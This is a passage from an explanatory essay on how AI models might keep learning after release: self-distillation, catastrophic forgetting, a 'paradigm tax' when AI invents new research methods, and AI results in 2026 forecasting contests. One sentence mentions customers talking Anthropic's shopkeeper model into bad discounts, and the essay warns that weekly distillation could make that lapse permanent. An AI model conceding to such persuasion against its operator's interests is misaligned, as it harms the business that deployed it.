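Suppose the teacher learned during the week that a customer wants invoices on Mondays. When predicting the day, the teacher gives Monday 90 per cent and Friday 10 per cent, while the student gives each 50 per cent. The difference is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The two copies agree on most of the other words, where the difference is near zero, so the update mostly trains the student on what the teacher learned that week.

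Unlike ordinary RL, self-distillation needs no grader and gives feedback on every word. It also avoids teaching the model to reproduce everything people said that week, including small talk, as training directly on the transcript would.

One problem with self-distillation is that if the student makes an early mistake, the rest of its answer builds on it, and the teacher's feedback on those later words may be of little use. Patel mentions a possible remedy, which is to have the teacher rewrite the answer from that point onwards. A more basic problem is that the student can learn only what the teacher picked up in context. If customers spent the week talking the model into bad discounts, as they did with Anthropic's shopkeeper, self-distillation could make that temporary lapse persist.

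Training on new material can also damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Infinite Faculty argues that this matters less than it used to. Larger models forget less, apparently because they have room to store new lessons without disturbing old ones, and models with broad initial training also forget less. Developers already train language models in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. This is a good argument, but developers choose the data for those stages and test the result before release. They would have much less control over weekly updates from thousands of workplaces.

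Infinite Faculty argues that the harder problem is getting each lesson to make the next one easier. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up another one faster and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models have trained on far more material, but it helps them much less when they learn a new field. Combining search, note-taking and distillation might be enough, with cost as the main obstacle. Or models may need a design in which short-term and long-term learning are less separate.

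Patel's more speculative idea, that a model could practise in a simulation it has built of a user's work, is harder to carry out when the world has changed. A model with last year's knowledge will tend to simulate last year's workplace. It can add a new tax form if someone supplies it, but it can't easily add a shift in what customers want, because that is hard to find out. The practice would also use a great deal of computing for a single user, so the cost couldn't be spread across many users.

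Patel nevertheless expects some mixture of these methods to work by the end of 2027. He imagines a model that works alongside someone for a week and then gets a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the developer distils the week's lessons into the shared model. Each round would extend the model's skills to closely related tasks, until most improvement came from use instead of training before release. Coverage would then keep growing after release, but only because models had become much better at learning from a little experience.

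### When AI changes its own field

The changes discussed so far come from outside the model, but Forethought describes a case in which AI systems would make their own training data obsolete. It calls the resulting loss a "paradigm tax".

Forethought expects some AI systems to match human AI researchers despite learning inefficiently. They would do this by training on a huge amount of human material about today's methods, including millions of explanatory posts, billions of lines of code, and practice tasks based on real software. If they then invented something as important as the transformer, there would be no textbooks, tutorials or discussions about it to train on, and the systems might fall back below human level at AI research.

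People can also discover an idea before they understand it well. Forethought points out that physicists understand general relativity far better today than Einstein did in 1917, thanks to a century of further work. Human researchers would also lack textbooks on the new invention, but they would need fewer examples than an AI would to learn how to use it.

Forethought argues that adding an AI's paper about its invention to the next model's training data may not be enough to teach that model to use the invention well. Models learned about transformers from a vast number of posts and programs that used the idea in different settings, as well as from the original paper. An AI company could generate similarly varied material for each new invention, but this takes computing power. It could also improve the learning methods. If it did neither, it would have to avoid promising inventions that its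 systems couldn't use well, which would also slow progress.

The strange programming languages provide some evidence that a lack of training examples might be only a modest handicap with new tools, since GPT-5.4 made up for it by using Python. But that worked because Python could do everything the new languages could, whereas a really new research method might have no familiar equivalent.

Forethought concludes that the tax would slow AI progress but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 9 and 6.75 months. If the tax adds 50 per cent to each, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each is still faster than the last. This conclusion depends on the tax staying roughly constant. If each invention were stranger than the one before and the tax rose from 20 to 60 to 120 per cent, they would take 14.4, 14.4 and 14.9 months, and progress would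 no longer accelerate. Forethought expects AI systems eventually to learn efficiently enough that the tax disappears, which would make a rising tax a temporary problem. Its estimate of how soon that happens therefore matters more than the tax on any single invention.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) is an early, small-scale test of this. An agent works through a series of machine learning projects, proposing ideas, running the code and choosing a final solution within a fixed budget. The paper measures whether the agent's earlier projects affect where it starts on the next one, what it tries and how well it finishes. An agent that carried over a lot would need less of the material that Forethought thinks a company would have to generate.

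### Forecasting what happened next

Developers can't train a model on events that haven't happened yet, so forecasting contests are a good test of whether a system can keep up with a changing world. AI systems did very well in these contests in 2026.

On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Hundreds of people and programs had entered the contest on Metaculus, a forecasting website. They predicted such things as the price of crude oil, the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Forecasts scored higher the closer they were to the truth and the longer they stayed close.

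The winning program belonged to Jeffrey Liang, who estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

Hindustan Times doesn't say which tools Liang's program used, but Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* relays the maker's description of GreeneiBot2, which won a separate Metaculus contest for bots in the spring. GreeneiBot2 sends each question to several news and web search services at once, and takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the answer so that a model can read them. It then makes several forecasts with language models and combines them.

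Programs like this are language models with fixed weights and good access to current information. The AIA Forecaster's poor score without search suggests that this access is essential. In a survey of bot makers from an earlier season, summarised in *AI forecasting in 2026*, programs with more research sources tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42). *AI forecasting in 2026* also estimates that good software around a model helps about as much as nine months of progress in the models.

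In the spring contest, Metaculus ran many models with the same instructions and the same news service. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points per question and GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6, although GPT-5.2's training data was 11 months more recent. The difference was too small to show that GPT-5.1 was better, but the comparison suggests that newer training data gives little advantage in forecasting when both models can read the news.

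The contests give less support to the claim that AI has overtaken the best human forecasters. In the spring, Metaculus compared the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions, and hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. For yes-or-no questions that resolved yes, the score was:

100 × ln( bots' probability / professionals' probability )

The bots' average score across all the questions was −1.25, so they typically gave the actual outcome about 1 per cent less probability than the professionals did. A year earlier they had scored −20, or about 18 per cent less. This latest gap could have been due to chance, but when Metaculus ranked everyone individually, nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot.

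In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) still compares recent tournament successes to exhibition matches. Metaculus Cup entrants aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and its questions cover only about the next four months. The article's author works with Preseen, a forecasting start-up, so he has no commercial reason to play down the systems' successes. A forecaster at another start-up, Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge in forecasts spanning years.

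Start-ups can also use past events to improve a forecasting program. They give it only the information available on some earlier date, compare its forecast with what happened, change the instructions and run it again. A person who knows how an election ended can't forget the result and start over. But the method works properly only for events after the model's training ended, because the model may already have learned the outcomes of earlier ones. Start-ups therefore have fewer past events to use with each newer model.

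Even a perfect record in these contests would mainly show skill at familiar tasks with new facts. Models had not trained on the 2026 oil price, but they had trained on decades of writing about oil markets and could look up the latest figures. Telling the Future describes how an AI system can research the history behind almost every part of a forecast, while a person has to rely on judgement for much of it. That advantage shrinks when a question has no close precedent.

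Decision-makers often ask conditional questions, about what would happen if they took some action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how cutting police budgets would affect crime. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on these questions.
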